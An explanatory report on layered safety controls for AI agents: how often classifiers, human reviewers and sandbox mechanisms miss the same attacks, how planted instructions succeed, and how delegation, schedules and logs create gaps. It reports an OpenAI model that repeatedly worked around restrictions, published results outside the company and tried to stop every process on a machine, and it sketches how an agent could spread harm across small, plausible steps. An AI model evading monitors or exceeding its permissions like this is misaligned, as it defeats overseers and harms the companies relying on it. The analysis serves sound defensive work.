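### Two checks that miss the same commands

People often justify several layers of control with a multiplication. If one check misses 10% of dangerous actions and another misses 20%, both together should miss 2%. This is correct only if the checks fail independently. In general,

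P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, a tester and the classifier both judged each dangerous command, so the two calculations can be compared. The classifier missed 116 of the commands.

| | If the checks were independent | In the study |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the classifier | 116 | 116 |
| Caught by the tester among these | About 16 | 6 |
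| Missed by both | About 100 (9.5%) | 110 (10.4%) |

The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of those the classifier had missed. If each command counts as a separate observation, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. However, Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the study used, and the result is less certain if many testers received the same few. A likely explanation for the gap is that some dangerous commands look ordinary to both people and models.

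The overlap accounts for only about ten commands, though, and the larger problem is that the testers caught so few. Yan's case-by-case participants blocked 60% of overreach. If a person had caught dangerous commands at that rate, and the two checks had been independent, about 46 of the 116 would have remained, or 4.4% of the total.

Checks that use different evidence can also miss the same failures. In the study by Setia and colleagues, one judge read the record of each run and the other inspected the files and systems left behind. Of 127 harmful runs, the first judge missed 51 and the second missed 28. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 11 of the same runs, but they both missed 18.

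Anthropic writes that Claude Code's scan for planted instructions and its action classifier "compound", but its post doesn't include the number of attacks each check missed, so outsiders can't calculate the benefit of using both.

Multiplying failure rates works better when one of the controls is a network limit, because the limit fails when somebody has listed the wrong host or left a route open, which has little to do with how convincing an attack looks. The limit helps only with harms that use the network.

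No permission policy in Claude Managed Agents applies both server evaluation and human review to every call. Under always_ask, a person decides without a server evaluation. Under auto, a person reviews only the calls that the server leaves undecided, so a dangerous call that the server misclassifies as safe runs without human review.

Suppose an agent makes 100 dangerous calls under auto. The server refuses 80, wrongly allows 10 and leaves 10 undetermined. If the people who review the undetermined calls are as lenient as Anthropic's testers, they approve about nine, and about 19 dangerous calls run in total. If the company's application instead denies every undetermined call, only 10 dangerous calls run, but the application also blocks any harmless calls that were left undetermined.

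A company that wants both checks on every call can set the tool to always_ask and have its own application run a classifier before showing the request to a person.

### Security mechanisms switched on and off

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of how much individual mechanisms help. It gave coding agents 23 legitimate tasks in environments that also contained planted instructions or malicious files. The agents ran in six harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, all with the model GLM-5.2, for 2,500 runs in total. For nine mechanisms, the study compared runs with the mechanism on and off where the harness allowed it. Software checked which task requirements the agent had met and which of the attacker's intended effects had occurred.

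| Mechanism | Attack effects without it | With it | Task requirements met without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second model answers permission requests | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
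| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Permissions for MCP tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Distrust of a project's own settings | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Filter for planted instructions | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Each row is based on different tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the mechanisms. Within rows, most mechanisms helped, but several left about half of the attack effects in place.

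Network isolation was very effective. With it, 162 more task checks failed, but 161 of those needed the network, so an agent whose task needs no outside connection should lose little. This favours putting the exchange rates in a file for the invoice agent, so that it doesn't need the network to get them.

Forbidding certain commands improved the agent's work because some attacks damaged it. In one task, the agent copied a secret signing key into its report, so the report failed its requirements. Given Roy's list of 586 rules, the low figure of 1.3% shouldn't reassure readers. Zhu and colleagues tested a small number of prepared attacks, and in another part of the benchmark they saw an agent perform a forbidden operation in a way the rules didn't block.

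The filter for planted instructions made little difference, reducing attack effects from 16 to 14 in 60 checks. Zhu and colleagues could make this comparison only in the gptme harness, whose filter looks for explicit attack phrases, while these attacks resembled ordinary steps of the work. The comparison doesn't measure Anthropic's scan, which they couldn't switch off in Claude Code.

The results also differ widely between products, which the averages don't show. Limits on file locations eliminated the attack effects in Codex but made no difference in Claude Code. A product's list of security features therefore doesn't show how much protection they give.

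Many of these features also stay off unless a user turns them on. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten mechanisms in each of 40 harnesses and confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 of the 400 combinations. It was off by default in 109 of those 205. They couldn't establish the facts in more than half of the cases involving closed-source products.

The test used one model, and a second model, rather than people, answered the permission requests. The test also varied only one mechanism at a time, so it can't show whether combining two stops more attacks than using the better one alone.

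### Harm spread over many steps

Most of these controls judge one action or one finished result, but an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. Suppose the company's application applies ledger corrections below 500 euros and sends a random quarter of them to the accountant. Over a month, the agent proposes 40 corrections of 450 euros, worth 18,000 euros in total, all in favour of the same supplier. The accountant reads about ten, and each looks plausible. The application could detect the pattern by adding up the corrections for each supplier, but only if somebody had thought to write that rule.

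OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company built to work on its own for very long periods and made available to some employees. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get past it. It twice got around a control, once to publish results outside the company and once while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

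OpenAI then made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, because the model had been getting worse at this as a run went on.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session when the model seems to be bypassing a limit. The user then decides whether the work continues.
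- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

To test the monitoring system, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of environments where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

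The account gives no counts, miss rate or false-alarm rate. OpenAI concedes that the model doesn't necessarily repeat the same behaviour in a rerun. OpenAI also changed the model and the monitoring together, so it's impossible to tell from the quiet weeks afterwards how much the monitor contributed. The "low severity" label is debatable too. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out.

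The design still addresses something that single checks can't. Requests to review a suspicious sequence should also be less frequent than requests to approve a command, which may help people pay attention, though OpenAI hasn't tested that.

In Claude Managed Agents, the auto policy considers the agent's earlier calls but returns a verdict on only one call at a time. A customer who wants a monitor like OpenAI's can write a program that reads the event stream and interrupts the session. That program would have less evidence than OpenAI's monitor, because OpenAI's model stated in its reasoning that it was working around a check, and customers of Anthropic's service don't receive the model's reasoning.

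### Work handed to other agents

An agent can also divide a task among other agents, which may then not receive the user's request. In Claude Code, a main agent's instruction to a subagent takes the place of a user message in the subagent's session. A classifier that judged only that session would treat whatever the main agent asked for as authorized.

Anthropic added two checks to auto mode. The first happens when the main agent hands work to a subagent, and it can block the handover. The second happens when the subagent returns its results, in case planted text misled the subagent while it worked. The classifier reviews everything the subagent did and, if it finds a problem, adds a warning to the results but still passes them on. The subagent's actions have already taken effect by then, so the warning can only influence what the main agent does next.

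On the hosted service, by contrast, the server doesn't treat a message between agents as the user's intent, so a main agent can't authorize an upload by asking a subagent to make it. But according to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the agents share the sandbox, its files and the credentials in the vault, although each has its own conversation. If the invoice agent assigns each supplier to a separate subagent, the one that reads the doctored invoice can alter the ledger export the others are using.

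Permission settings can also differ between agents in the same session, because a subagent that the customer has defined in advance uses its own tool configuration. If the customer sets bash to always_ask for the main agent but leaves a subagent at the default, the subagent can run any shell command in the shared sandbox without approval.

A customer allows delegation by adding a block to the agent's configuration. In the newest version of that block, the agent can by default define new subagents, which inherit its model and tools. It can also start workflow runs, in which a program it writes directs many other agents in the background. Customers who want to allow only the agents they have listed must switch off self-defined agents for both subagents and workflows.

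Permission policies apply to the tool calls that the agents in a workflow run make, but not to the start of the run. A customer can instruct the agent to describe its plan and wait for permission, but Anthropic points out that nothing enforces this instruction. A run is also harder to stop than a single agent, because an interrupt doesn't end the run. The session may be idle while a run is still open, so an application that treats an idle session as finished could use incomplete work.

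The hosted service prevents subagents from delegating further and allows a session at most 25 subagent threads at a time, not counting those of workflow runs. A session's spending cap also covers its workflow runs, which pause when the session reaches the cap. The cap limits how long agents can continue, but it doesn't prevent a single cheap command from doing great damage.

### Scheduled runs with nobody present

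Companies can schedule an agent to start work at fixed times, such as the first night of each month. Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* explains that each run starts a new session with a prepared message, so no one has to be present.

When nobody is available to answer, a session stalls at the first call to a tool set to `always_ask` or at the first undetermined call under `auto`. The application can avoid this by automatically denying such calls at night and telling the agent in the denial message to leave that step for the morning.

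A schedule can start a session with an outcome and a rubric, so a grader can run overnight. The grader may then be the only check on the report before the accountant arrives.

A scheduled deployment also keeps using one version of the agent. Suppose a developer notices strange commands in the June run and sets bash to always_ask in the agent's configuration. The July run will still use the old version, in which bash runs without approval, unless the developer also updates the deployment. Pausing the deployment prevents later scheduled runs but doesn't stop a session that has already started.

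The service records each attempt to start a run, but a successful entry means only that the session started. The agent may have finished, or it may have been waiting for approval for hours, so a company that checks only for errors can miss a stalled run. The spending cap applies to each run separately, so a nightly agent with a $20 cap could still spend about $600 in a month.

### Reconstructing a run from the event record

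When a control fails, the session's record can help the company find out what happened. For each call to a built-in or MCP tool, the evaluated_permission field gives the outcome of the permission check, and the evaluation field usually gives the policy and any reason code.

| evaluated_permission | Policy and reason code | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| allow | always_allow | The call ran without a judgement of its content |
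| allow | auto | The server considered the call safe |
| ask | always_ask | The customer required a person's decision |
| ask | auto, indeterminate | The server couldn't decide |
| deny | auto, high_risk | The server refused the call |
| deny | No evaluation | The tool wasn't enabled |

The auditor has to find the confirmation event with the same call ID to learn what the person decided, because the entry "ask" doesn't record it. Anthropic doesn't document a field in that event for the person's name, so the company's own application has to record who answered.

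Anthropic's *List Events* lets a developer retrieve past events in order and filter them by type. The company could list all calls that the server refused and read what the agent tried next. Several refusals followed by an allowed call with the same purpose would deserve attention, even if the allowed call looks harmless by itself. The company could also count the undetermined calls to estimate how often a night run will stall.

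Other events show any changes to the session's settings during the run, what the agents sent one another and the grader's result after each round. For the default invoice run, the auditor would find the command that uploaded the supplier list, marked "allow" under always_allow. The auditor would also find the false correction, but without a permission field.

Neither an approval request nor the record of a bash call includes the code of the script the call starts. If the script was already in the sandbox, its code may not appear anywhere in the record. Under its model policies, Anthropic also replaces some message content with a placeholder.

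Anyone at the company with permission to delete a session can also remove the evidence. A company that needs the record for an audit should copy the events to storage that neither the agent nor its developers can change.
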